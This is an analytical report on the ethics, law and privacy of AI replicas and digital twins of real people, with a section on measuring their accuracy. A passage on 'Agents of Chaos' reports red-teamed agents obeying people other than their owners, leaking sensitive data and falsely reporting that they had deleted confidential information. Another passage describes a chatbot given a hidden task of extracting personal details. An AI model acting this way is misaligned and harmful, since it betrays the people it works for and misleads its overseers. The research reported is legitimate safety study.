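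*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) sets a stricter standard. Under this standard, replicas should be based on what people intended before they died, much as a will or an advance directive is, and everyone else a replica involves should also give permission. Replicas should have very little freedom to act on their own, and should be "tools of memory, not instruments of influence". In the version of the night-bus case where Ana has died, her daughter's replica of her breaks this last rule, because its whole purpose is to influence the council.

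But wills also influence the living, and most people think the dead may leave instructions about their money, so it is hard to see why Ana may not leave a message for the council. A better reason for caution is that a replica produces *new* statements. If Ana recorded a message about the bus before she died, she approved every word. If she only signed a form that let her daughter make a replica, she approved the data, the model and perhaps the setting, but not the statements the replica later produced.

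After her death, Ana can't withdraw her consent either. Danaher and Nyholm want consent to continue for as long as the duplicate is in use, which is impossible once the person has died. The nearest substitute is consent with built-in limits. While alive, Ana could allow a replica to speak about the night bus for two years, using only what she had written on the subject, and name someone who can switch it off.

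### A framework based on harm

Nyholm also contributed to a newer proposal, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, by Hurshman, Voinea and 21 others (2026). It grew out of an experts' meeting in Singapore in September 2025, according to an earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes*. The first tier of its framework contains the main considerations, harm and proportionality. The second contains four values that support them: permission to use information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access.

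Hurshman and colleagues' account mostly overlaps with Danaher and Nyholm's conditions but differs most on the role of consent. Under Danaher and Nyholm's principle, a duplicate is permissible only if the person has consented. Hurshman and colleagues place permission among the supporting values, whose weight can vary between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment. They want people to judge duplicates as tools for particular contexts, so the same model might be acceptable in a classroom but not in a hospital.

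A framework based on harm is flexible enough to handle cases that Danaher and Nyholm's principle doesn't cover. For example, it can justify a museum's replica of a historical figure even though nobody has given permission. It also helps compare two uses that both lack consent, which is harder to do with a list of sufficient conditions.

Ana's case shows the drawback of a framework based on harm. Suppose the twin is accurate, nobody leaks anything, and the council keeps the bus because of the twin. Ana benefits, and it is hard to identify any harm to her. The framework could still object by counting her loss of control over her own voice as a harm. But "harm" would then include what consent was supposed to protect, and calling the framework harm-based would tell us little. It seems clearer to say that simulating Ana in a public decision without asking her wrongs her even when it helps her,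 and to use harm and proportionality to judge how serious the wrong is.

### Christopher Pelkey's victim statement

The most public test of these ideas concerned Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran whom Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed in a road rage incident in Arizona in 2021. A jury found Horcasitas guilty of manslaughter, and Judge Todd Lang sentenced him in Phoenix on 1 May 2025. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people had sent in written statements about the loss of Pelkey, and ten more spoke in court.

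Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, also played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed his killer. She had kept a list for two years of what she would say at the hearing, but she got stuck when writing her own statement. "I couldn't help hear his voice in my head," she told NPR in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*, an interview carried by WBHM. She wrote the script herself, so the AI supplied only the face and voice. Because the video could not respond to anyone, it was not the kind of semi-autonomous duplicate Danaher and Nyholm had in mind.

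The figure began by saying it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It said that he believed in forgiveness, and that in another life he and Horcasitas could have been friends. Lang told the court that he loved the statement and that the forgiveness felt genuine. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) reports that he contrasted this forgiveness with the wishes of the family, who had demanded the maximum sentence. "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence," he said. He then imposed the maximum of 10.5 years. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven.

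Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the video carried "undue emotional weight" and that its realism gave it false authority. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family replied that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos at such hearings. The state added that Wales had been close to her brother and that the script was consistent with a statement Pelkey himself had written, which another brother read in court.

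CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that on 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals threw out the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new one because the AI video of the victim was not reliable. The conviction stands. In the opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judges compared the video with photographs from an earlier case, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The photographs came close to the limit of what a court may consider, but they recorded something that had happened, whereas the video showed thoughts that came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

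The judges objected mainly because the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and Pelkey's own voice. The figure in the video also called itself "a true representation" of him. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the judges wrote. They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video.

How the video affected the sentence is less clear. The video expressed forgiveness, yet Lang gave a longer sentence than prosecutors had sought. A likeable, forgiving victim may have made the loss seem greater, or Lang may already have had 10.5 years in mind. The appeals court admitted that the record does not show exactly how the video influenced him, but inferred from his praise for it that it played some part. Wales thinks the coverage treated Lang unfairly. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that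 he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although the opinion quotes him returning to it several times. She also said that she had meant to sway him, as victims' families generally do.

The court was protecting Horcasitas, and its quoted reasoning does not depend on whether Pelkey would have agreed to the video. It would apply equally if Pelkey had signed a form allowing his sister to simulate him, because the words would still be her guesses about what he would say, unlike a message he had recorded himself. So consent to creating a replica may settle whether the operator has wronged the dead person without settling whether a listener should rely on what the replica says.

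As of early October, the court had not set a date for the new hearing. Wales told Gault that she is ready to read the same script herself to the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." Reading it herself would restore the distance the appeals court wanted, because everyone in the room would see a sister saying what she thinks her brother would have said.

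### Patients who cannot decide

In hospitals, people already have to decide what someone else would have wanted. When a patient cannot make decisions and has left no instructions that settle the matter, doctors commonly turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. Under the usual standard, *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the surrogate and doctors decide based on the patient's best interests.

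Surrogates often guess wrong about what a patient would want, and the job can be very distressing. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. An obvious objection is that substituted judgment is supposed to respect the patient as an individual, and relying on a statistic about similar people does this poorly. Perhaps most women of a patient's age would refuse a feeding tube after a severe stroke, but her age and sex are not her reasons for refusing one.

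In 2024 Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on material specific to the patient, such as emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions. In this report's terms, the first predictor works like a persona and the personalised one like a twin, or a replica if the patient can no longer speak.

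Suppose Ana has had the stroke and her daughter must decide about the tube. Her daughter can't bear to lose her and wants to say yes. The predictor, using years of Ana's messages, estimates a 70% chance that Ana would refuse. This could help the daughter separate her mother's wishes from her own, as the standard requires.

There are two good reasons to be more permissive about consent for Ana's predictor than in the council case. Somebody has to decide about the tube and nobody can ask Ana, so the alternative to the prediction is another person's guess. The prediction also serves Ana's own choice about her body, while the firm's twin served the council. However, the model reads private messages that she may have wanted to keep from her daughter and her doctors. A patient might gladly let a relative decide but hate the idea of software going through her emails. The best solution is to ask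 people while they are well, on the form where they name a surrogate. For patients who were never asked, a cautious hospital could limit the model to material the surrogate is already allowed to see.

The form of the answer also matters. The daughter can weigh an estimate of 70% as evidence and disagree with it. If the software instead said "let me go" in Ana's voice, the daughter would seem to be hearing a decision that her mother never made, which is the same problem as with the video in Arizona. If Ana had left written instructions that covered the tube, they should take priority over any prediction, because they record her choice.

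The same technology is spreading to related cases. In *What might Confucius say?*, Jecker, Nie and Ho (2026) ask what Confucian ethics implies for digital doppelgängers of patients who are comatose, dying or newly dead. *Non-death loss and GenAI* discusses simulating people with conditions such as dementia as they were before they fell ill. It recommends consent from both the person (or a surrogate) and the caregiver who will use the simulation, with regular reassessment as the person's abilities change. It also recommends restricting use where the person gave no earlier consent and has no valid surrogate.

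Dementia makes continuing consent especially hard. A man might agree to a simulation at 65, then at 72 become upset whenever his wife talks to it. If he no longer understands what the simulation is, his distress isn't a considered withdrawal of consent. But he can still suffer from seeing his wife prefer the earlier version of him. His earlier agreement shouldn't settle the matter, and he loses nothing if the simulation is switched off.

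### Who can consent for a persona?

An invented persona, such as a fictional cleaner in a particular town, isn't based on any one person, so no individual's permission seems necessary. The text used to train the model behind it came from a vast number of people, each of whom contributed very little. But the town's real cleaners still have an interest in what the persona says, because listeners may assume they share its views.

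Asking every cleaner would be impractical, and if the council could reach them all, it would have little need for the persona. A majority vote would not be enough either. Ana gives up only her own claim when she consents to a twin, but a cleaner who votes for a persona would also be giving up her colleagues' claims, including those of a colleague who thinks the persona gets her completely wrong.

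Some groups can decide together. If the cleaners had a union, its members could authorise it to approve a persona, at least on subjects within its remit and only on behalf of members. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples similarly directs states to seek "free, prior and informed consent" through the peoples' own representative institutions, which keeps officials from picking a convenient spokesperson. A tribal government could oversee a persona just as a committee of refugees could oversee Amina.

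Night-shift cleaners, people with bad knees and voters under 30 mostly have no institution that can consent for them. An operator who claims to have such a group's consent because an advisory panel approved the persona is claiming too much, although the panel can still help by finding errors. If consent were strictly required, every persona of an unorganised group would be impermissible, even one that a councillor uses privately to think of questions. It makes more sense to judge these personas by how people use them. A council officer, for example, can reasonably use one to work out what to ask night-shift cleaners.

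### What the law protects

Laws on digital replicas mostly address other problems. Public Knowledge's *Digital Replicas, Part I* describes how cheap synthetic voices could take work from voice actors and how companies could use someone's likeness in an advertisement without permission. These economic harms depend on a recognisable face or voice, so legislators have written the rules around those features.

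The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 targets intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The NO FAKES Act, a broader bill that members of both parties reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, defines a digital replica by voice and visual likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voice to the state's existing protection for a person's name, photograph and likeness. The Danish government proposed in 2025 to amend copyright law to cover realistic digital imitations of a person's features, such as appearance and voice, with protection lasting 50 years after death.

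*Beloved Afterlives* (2026) cites two 2024 California laws in its discussion of AI "resurrection". AB 2602 comes closest to requiring permission for each setting. It applies to contract terms that let a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. AB 1836 restricts replicas of dead people in films, recordings and similar works.

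AB 1836 would do little for Ana. It covers people whose name, voice or likeness has commercial value when they die or because of their death, and few cleaners meet that condition. The right to give permission generally passes to close family unless the dead person arranged otherwise. So even if Ana were famous, her daughter might well hold the right to object to her own replica of Ana.

In *From bones to bytes*, Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act gives rights to the dead, though individual countries can add their own rules. They propose letting people leave directives about their data and appoint trustees to carry them out, with a right to have a digital twin continued or erased.

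Cunneen and colleagues compare today's situation with grave robbing in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when medical schools needed bodies. A professor in Dublin advised his students that the law could not punish them for taking only a corpse, but that they could be hanged for taking even a stocking with it, because stockings were property and bodies were not. Replica laws have a similar gap, since they protect a person's face and voice but not their opinions. California's definition, for example, requires a highly realistic voice or visual likeness that people can readily identify as a particular individual, so it does not cover a twin that answers only in text.

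The firm could sell the council a written account of what Ana thinks about buses, debt and her employer without breaking any of the replica laws described here. Other laws cover parts of this gap. Data protection law may restrict what the firm does with a living person's interview. A person may also be able to sue for defamation if their twin misrepresents them in a damaging way, but not if it represents them accurately.

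## Privacy when a person's views are modelled

An accurate twin can still reveal a great deal about Ana to strangers. She chose to tell an interviewer about her bad knee and her sister's debts, but that doesn't entitle the council to know about them, or about what a model can infer from them.

### Contextual integrity

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to describe it to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five features of a flow that these norms govern: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the sender passes the information to the recipient.

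In the interview, Ana was the sender and a researcher was the recipient. The transmission principle was that her answers would be used for a study of working life. She was also the subject, except in the part about debts, where the subject was her sister. When the firm sells the twin's answers to the council, it changes the recipient and the transmission principle. This would violate Ana's privacy even if the facts were not secret. For example, the driver of the 4.40 bus sees her every morning, but he would still wrong her if he told a man who had been following her which bus she takes.

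Tech Policy Press uses the phrase "contextual integrity" for Danaher and Nyholm's fifth condition, which concerns where a duplicate may appear. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity concerns where information may go, so a duplicate could satisfy either one and fail the other.

The theory is harder to apply to practices so new that they have no settled norms. Nissenbaum starts from the norms of the established setting and asks whether the new flow of information serves that setting's purposes better. Research interviews depend on people telling a stranger things they would not tell their employer. If firms resell those interviews as digital twins, people will have good reason to say less, which damages the interviews that the twins are built from.

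Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues' *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) found some evidence that people judge privacy by context. The researchers built a tool that drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories, and the users rated 215 of these inferences. On a five-point scale, their average comfort was 3.75 with the AI platform using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside tools using it to take actions. Only the recipient and the purpose changed, and this gap was the largest effect in the ratings of who should have access. The study can't show how comfortable the public is, because it had only 18 participants and most of them use AI daily.

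### What the operator collects

The firm got its transcript from an interview, but an operator may not need to interview anyone. Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and affiliation, searches public sources and assembles a profile. More than 90% of the facts it found were accurate, and each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3.

Some of these facts appear outright on a web page, and a model can infer others from a single document. The facts that are hardest to guard against come from combining sources. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a student posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, hiding their name but mentioning that it is their first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The city has only one university and the conference publishes a list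 of accepted papers, so an agent can find the student's name even though neither post contains it.

Deleting posts may not protect a person's privacy. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large social platforms and found that half explicitly use what people publish for inference by language models. They also describe leaks in which AI search tools kept showing profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. Often someone else had also published the information, such as a university that announced its scholarship winners.

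An AI interviewer can also draw out more than a person means to give. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave a chatbot the public task of making conversation and the hidden task of steering users toward answers that revealed personal details. Models available in 2023 could do this in a simulated test. Ana talks freely to her delegate because it acts on her behalf. As far as she knows, it has no such hidden task, but the company behind the app may receive everything she tells it.

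### What the model infers

Monteiro and colleagues distinguish an AI system's *memory*, which holds facts a user has provided, from *inference*, which goes beyond anything the user stated. A person can check a transcript for facts they regret mentioning, but checking it for everything a model could infer is much harder.

Staab and colleagues drew attention to this problem by collecting 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asking nine language models to guess eight attributes of the writers, including age, income, location and place of birth. The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. When one commenter complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Even after the researchers ran the comments through commercial anonymisation tools, the models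 could still infer many attributes from local slang and other context.

The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles themselves rather than getting the correct answers from the Reddit users. The score therefore measures how well a model agrees with careful human readers. Even so, the models worked 240 times faster than humans at a hundredth of the cost, so an operator can now profile a whole town in the way a private detective could profile one resident.

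A twin in a deliberation mostly voices opinions, and models can infer those too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked two models to decide whether people were Republicans or Democrats. They used arguments by 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users whom they classified by how popular the users were in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They scored the models by macro F1, on which random guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect guessing gets 1.

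GPT-4o scored 0.75 at guessing Debate.org users' politics from their political arguments and 0.69 from their arguments on other topics. On Reddit, it scored 0.80 from non-political forums. Texts about religion, science and health revealed more about a person's politics than texts about sport, music or fashion. The model did poorly on many single texts, but it also reported its confidence in each guess, and the researchers got their best results by counting only the most confident guesses. Some cues were cultural references that have become politically charged, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

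Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so these scores probably understate what an operator could do now. But the Reddit users were committed partisans, and the models had only two parties to choose from. Someone like Ana, who may care about buses and not much about parties, would be harder to classify, though a model required to choose would still assign her a party.

It would be unfair to expect people to protect their privacy by watching what they say, because they often cannot tell what a model could infer from it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer from short pieces of text, and the participants did only a little better than chance. Inferences also surprised participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues, who were least comfortable with those that were both intrusive and unexpected. Comfort with these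 averaged 1.74 out of 5, against 3.17 for inferences that were intrusive but unsurprising. When an inference surprised them, most participants objected less to the information itself than to how the system could have obtained it.

### When the guess is wrong

Suppose the council officer asks the twin how Ana votes, and it names a party she has never supported. It may seem that this cannot invade her privacy, because privacy protects information about a person and a falsehood about Ana contains none. Her actual vote is as secret as before, so her complaint should be that the firm misrepresented her.

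But the firm did not know that the guess was wrong. It tried to infer her politics from an interview about work and passed the result to a public body, and it would have done the same if the guess had been right. If doing this would have been impermissible with a correct guess, it is still impermissible with a wrong one, just as a burglar who finds an empty safe has still broken into the house.

Wrong guesses also come from the same source as right ones. Suppose half the town supports each of two parties, and everyone knows that the twins name a person's party correctly four times in five. If Ana's twin names the first party, a councillor should raise his estimate that she supports it from 50% to 80%. Ana actually supports the second party, so the answer misleads him. But if he asks about a hundred residents, his estimates will move closer to the truth for roughly eighty of them, and no resident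 can rely on being among the other twenty.

A wrong guess can also pressure a person into revealing the truth. If there are only two parties and Ana tells the officer that the twin is mistaken, she reveals her vote. If she keeps quiet, people may go on believing the twin. The firm has taken away her earlier option of not having the subject come up at all.

Monteiro and colleagues found that participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they rated inaccurate and 15 they rated accurate. This doesn't settle the philosophical question, because people may dislike a false inference just because it is false. Some participants wanted errors corrected, while others accepted that an accurate inference existed but wanted to restrict who could use it, which suggests that they saw two different problems.

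The argument about the firm's attempt does not cover the everyday guesses people make about each other's politics. A colleague who silently wonders how Ana votes does her no wrong, even if he guesses right. Unlike the colleague, the firm used material she gave for another purpose and told someone else the result under her name. An operator who invents a cleaner persona and assigns it a political party does neither, so the persona may stereotype cleaners but does not invade Ana's privacy. A twin that attributes a private opinion to her invades her privacy whether or not the guess is right, and a wrong guess also misrepresents her.

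### What agents disclose

Ana's own delegate has permission to know about her knee, her sister and her finances, but it could mention them to the wrong people. Even a fact that looks harmless can be sensitive if the wrong person learns it. Ana would pay a higher fare to keep the 4.40 bus, and she wants her delegate to offer this if the council is about to cut the route. If the delegate tells the bus company at the start, the company learns how much it can charge her. A filter that blocks medical and financial details might well let the delegate disclose her willingness to pay more.

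Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how agents with access to private information behave around other people. They gave agents email accounts, persistent memory and access to the messaging platform Discord, and assigned each one an owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. Strangers could also exploit weak identity checks by posing as an owner.

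Agents also reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client to keep a secret, without properly checking that the information was gone. If Ana tells her delegate to forget her sister's debts and it says it has, she needs a way to check.

The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one success to demonstrate each, and the agents resisted some of the attacks. The models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also have successors now. But a public meeting about a contested bus route could attract people with similar motives, and they would need to succeed only once to learn something that Ana can't make them forget.

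An attacker does not need access to the files, either. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites research that recovered private information from agents' memories just by sending them questions. It also cites work on how skills that agents learn can retain sensitive details from earlier interactions, which matters if the same company runs delegates for Ana and her employer.

One remedy is to show people what their agents do. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* describes a tool from the institute that lets users see when an agent collects or shares sensitive data and whether this matches the privacy policy. The tool would catch an agent that violates the policy, but a policy can also permit data collection or sharing that Ana would never expect.

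The agent could also consider the context before it speaks. Monteiro and colleagues cite research in which language models applied contextual integrity badly on their own but did better when a prompt made them reason through its elements. A delegate could check who is listening, whom the information concerns and on what terms Ana provided it.

Having the agent predict whether Ana would mind would be riskier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, compared simulated people with real participants in 15 studies. In one of those studies, people who could control which of their answers would be published disclosed *more* sensitive information, and a good simulation should reproduce this. The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models did not reliably do better. Some set-ups scored above 95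 on particular tests, especially when the prompt told the agent to reason imperfectly, as people do. These tests used personas and measured whole populations, so a well-informed delegate might do better for one person. Still, Ana would be safer telling the agent in advance which subjects are off limits, and safer again leaving those subjects out of its memory.

### Is there a trade-off between fidelity and privacy?

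Leaving things out may make the agent represent Ana less faithfully. In the model by Chen, Huang and Luo, for example, Ana has to give up some privacy to be represented more faithfully.

Using less personal data to model someone's views may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,052 Americans, digital twins lost only a little accuracy after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview. Summaries that kept the facts but dropped the participants' phrasing also worked nearly as well as the full interviews. Operators who claim to need every word of someone's life story should therefore have to show why.

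But cutting the interview to a fifth of its length may not reduce the privacy risk by as much. If a twin can still predict a participant's views from what remains, those views are still exposed. The cuts were also random, while Ana would want to remove particular subjects. Even if she removed every mention of her sister's debts, a model might still infer money trouble in the family from her extra shifts.

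Limiting what the twin is for helps more. A twin that only answers questions about the night bus needs Ana's shifts, her route and her views on fares, plus her knee trouble if it affects how far she can walk to a stop. The operator can leave everything else, such as her childhood and the rest of her health, out of the prompt and have the twin decline other questions. This makes the twin useless as a general model of Ana, but only the firm loses by that.

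"Fidelity" is also ambiguous. It can mean matching what a person thinks or matching what she would choose to say. Park and colleagues scored their twins against participants' answers to research questionnaires, and people will tell a researcher things they would not say at a public meeting. A twin that reproduces such answers is faithful to what Ana thinks, but to speak faithfully for her it must also keep quiet where she would. At the meeting, Ana would talk about the timetable and leave her sister out of it. If her twin explains that she needs the job because of the family's debts, it gives her reasons accurately but does not act as she would have.

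The better an operator can predict Ana, the less she can keep from that operator. But an agent can become better at speaking for her without revealing more to the people listening, because speaking for her well includes being discreet.

### The data rules for 1,052 simulated Americans

Because their interviews are revealing, Park and colleagues spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that the models would aim to simulate how they might behave or answer survey questions, and that other researchers might get access for strictly academic purposes. They replaced names with pseudonyms but warned that complete anonymity would be hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more from the same interview than current ones could.

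Participants can withdraw at any time, even after finishing the study. The researchers promise to honour requests for removal "to the best of our ability" for the first 25 years after the study ends. They will also tell participants about major changes in the models' capabilities that may affect their privacy. This goes well beyond the usual consent form, which asks people to agree once to the risks assessed at the time.

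The 2024 version of the study proposed two levels of access. Academic researchers could see combined results on fixed tasks, such as a subgroup's average answer to a survey question. To put their own questions to individual twins, they would have to explain their purpose and the possible harm to participants, and Stanford would log what they did. Nobody would receive the full set of transcripts. To justify this caution, Park and colleagues described a worst case in which someone manipulates a twin and attributes its defamatory statements to the real participant.

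The current version describes a narrower arrangement, in which researchers can apply to use participants' de-identified survey answers and the twins' answers to the same surveys in academic research. Park and colleagues have not publicly released the interviews or the twins, and they rule out commercial use of either.

These rules protect participants much better than the firm protects Ana, but they leave some questions open. The youngest participants were 18 in 2024, so they will be in their forties when the promise of removal expires, with much of their working lives ahead. It is unclear whether a relative may ask for removal if a participant dies before then. Deleting a transcript also deletes a twin that is just that transcript in a prompt, but the researchers also fine-tuned models on participants' answers, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is much harder.

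The participants' consent also does not cover everyone in the interviews. People who tell their life stories talk about their families, so the transcripts must describe many former spouses, parents and children who never consented. Participants know in general what the twins are for, but they do not approve each question a researcher asks. A participant who is happy to be simulated for research on trust might object to a study of which voters are easiest to mislead.

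### Group privacy

*Group privacy* is the idea that people have an interest in what others can learn about them as members of a group, and that protecting each individual's data does not fully protect this interest. For example, a night-shift cleaner who refuses every interview can still lose some privacy when her colleagues accept. They share her hours, wages and bus routes, so their answers help a model predict hers.

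Suppose the bus company asks the firm's twins how far it could raise the night fare before cleaners stopped paying. Every cleaner the firm interviewed has agreed, and the firm reports only an average. The company then raises the fare for all cleaners, including those who refused. Leaving out names doesn't protect them, because the company can set the fare without knowing who anyone is.

The findings by Lee and colleagues show why people can't fully protect the privacy of their views by being careful about what they say. A model can infer a person's politics from a remark about Tesla only because many other people with known politics have talked about Tesla. How much Ana's words reveal therefore depends partly on what people like her have already said.

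Fenwick and Jurcys, writing for Tech Policy Press, propose "data dominion", under which people would own their twins and have enforceable rights over the data behind them. Data would stay private unless the person opted in, and software could process it on the person's own device. (Jurcys co-founded a personal data company.) These rights would help Ana against the firm, but nobody owns the correlation between cleaning offices at night and needing the 4.40. It is also unclear who would own information about her sister's debts, which are part of both women's lives.

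Letting groups veto such knowledge would be too restrictive. Medical researchers learn about smokers' risks from the smokers who take part in studies, and this benefits smokers who don't. It would be wrong to stop that research because some smokers would rather nobody knew. A better test is how someone intends to use the knowledge and whether the group can contest it. The council could use the same twins to find out which departures cleaners depend on, publish the result and invite cleaners to correct it.

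### The GDPR

If Ana's town is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of what the firm does. The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (quoted in Staab et al.). The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that personal data includes opinions and assessments of a person as well as facts, so the definition can cover what a twin says about Ana and what it says in her name.

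The regulation also limits firms to purposes compatible with the one for which they collected the data, a rule that closely resembles contextual integrity. Selling answers to a council is a very different purpose from studying working life. The firm would have to tell Ana about the new purpose before starting and have a legal basis for it, such as her consent.

European law gives political opinions extra protection as "special-category" data, along with health, religion, trade union membership and some other subjects. It forbids using such data unless an exception applies, for example if the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the information public. In 2022 the Court of Justice applied this protection to sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data, in a case about officials whose declarations named their partners and so could reveal their sexual orientation.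 By the same reasoning, a party preference that a model infers from Ana's remarks about work is special-category data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, so a wrong guess about someone's politics can also violate their data rights.

It is less clear whether a view about one bus route is a political opinion. A narrow reading would cover views on parties and ideologies, while a broad one would cover views on anything a council might vote on, and so bring almost every twin in a public deliberation under the stricter rules. The broad reading seems reasonable for a twin that speaks to officials under a real person's name, since people can suffer for their views on local questions too.

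The regulation defines *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as preferences, behaviour or performance at work, which is what a twin does. But the best-known safeguard, a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, applies only when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on that person. Councillors who vote on a bus route after reading a twin's statement are making their own decision, and it is not about Ana. She would have a stronger case if her employer asked the twin whether she was about to quit and refused her a promotion because of its answer. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

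The regulation also requires personal data to be accurate, and people can have errors corrected. This works well when a twin gives the wrong bus time, but less well for predictions, because the firm can reply that "Ana would probably accept a minibus" is an accurate record of what its model predicted. That reply is weaker if the twin says "I would accept a minibus", since a listener will take that as Ana's view. To correct the statement, Ana may also have to disclose what she really thinks, so she may prefer to have it deleted.

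*Erasure* is simple when the twin is a transcript in a prompt. If Ana withdraws her consent and the firm has no other legal basis for keeping the transcript, the firm must delete it and generally tell those who received her data. Erasure is harder when a model has been trained on her interview. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in 2024 that developers cannot assume such a model is anonymous and that regulators should examine each case. Council minutes that quote the twin may also have to stay in the public archive, though the council could add a note that Ana never said the quoted words.

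None of these rights protects a persona's group as a whole. If the council's invented cleaner relates to no identifiable person, her opinions are not personal data, even if the town's real cleaners find them insulting. They might be personal data in a village with only one night-shift cleaner, because that person could be identified.

The GDPR gives the dead no rights, so Ana's protection could end on the day she dies, just as her daughter begins to gather her messages for a replica. She would be better protected in a country with its own rules, such as France, which lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data after death. Ana's sister would still be alive and could invoke the GDPR if the replica told the council about the debts.

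## How accurately simulations report what people think

The more often twins misrepresent people, the more Ana needs a right to correct hers. Published results range from impressive to barely better than guessing, partly because researchers measure different kinds of error.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose four night-shift cleaners rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they are to pay a higher fare to keep the night bus. The other passengers average 40. A simulation could get the cleaners wrong in several ways:

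| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Individual error | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Error in the average | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Flattening | 53 | 51 | 49 | 47 | 50 |
| Caricature | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 85 |

*Individual error* means attributing the wrong view to a particular person. In the second row, the group's average and spread are exactly right, but Ana's twin opposes what she supports. An *error in the average* puts the group's average too high or too low, even if the simulation ranks its members correctly. *Flattening* makes the members of a group sound more alike than they are, so Dev's opposition disappears although the average is correct. *Caricature* exaggerates whatever sets a group apart. The cleaners are in fact 10 points keener than other passengers, but the last row shows a difference of 45 points.

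A correct average can still be useless. If half the cleaners need a bus at 1.00 and half need one at 4.40, the average time is 2.50, when none of them needs a bus.

### Normalised accuracy

To measure individual error, researchers ask a person and their twin the same questions and count how often the answers match. But people also contradict themselves. If Ana would answer a question differently in two weeks' time, it seems unfair to expect her twin to get it right. *Normalised accuracy* allows for this:

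$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{agreement between twin and person}}{\text{person's agreement with their own earlier answers}}$$

If the twin matches 68% of Ana's answers, and Ana repeats 80% of her answers when asked again, the twin's normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The twin still gets 32 of every 100 answers wrong, though readers can easily mistake 0.85 for the share it gets right.

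A score of 1 isn't perfect either, because a twin can score higher. If an undecided person answers yes to a question 80% of the time, at random, any two of her answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always answers yes agrees with her 80% of the time, so it scores 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18.

The bottom of the scale is a more serious problem, because a twin built without any information about Ana can score well if most people give the same answers. The study by Park and colleagues, which built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews, includes the figures needed to check this. Participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The last column below shows how much of the gap each method closes between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

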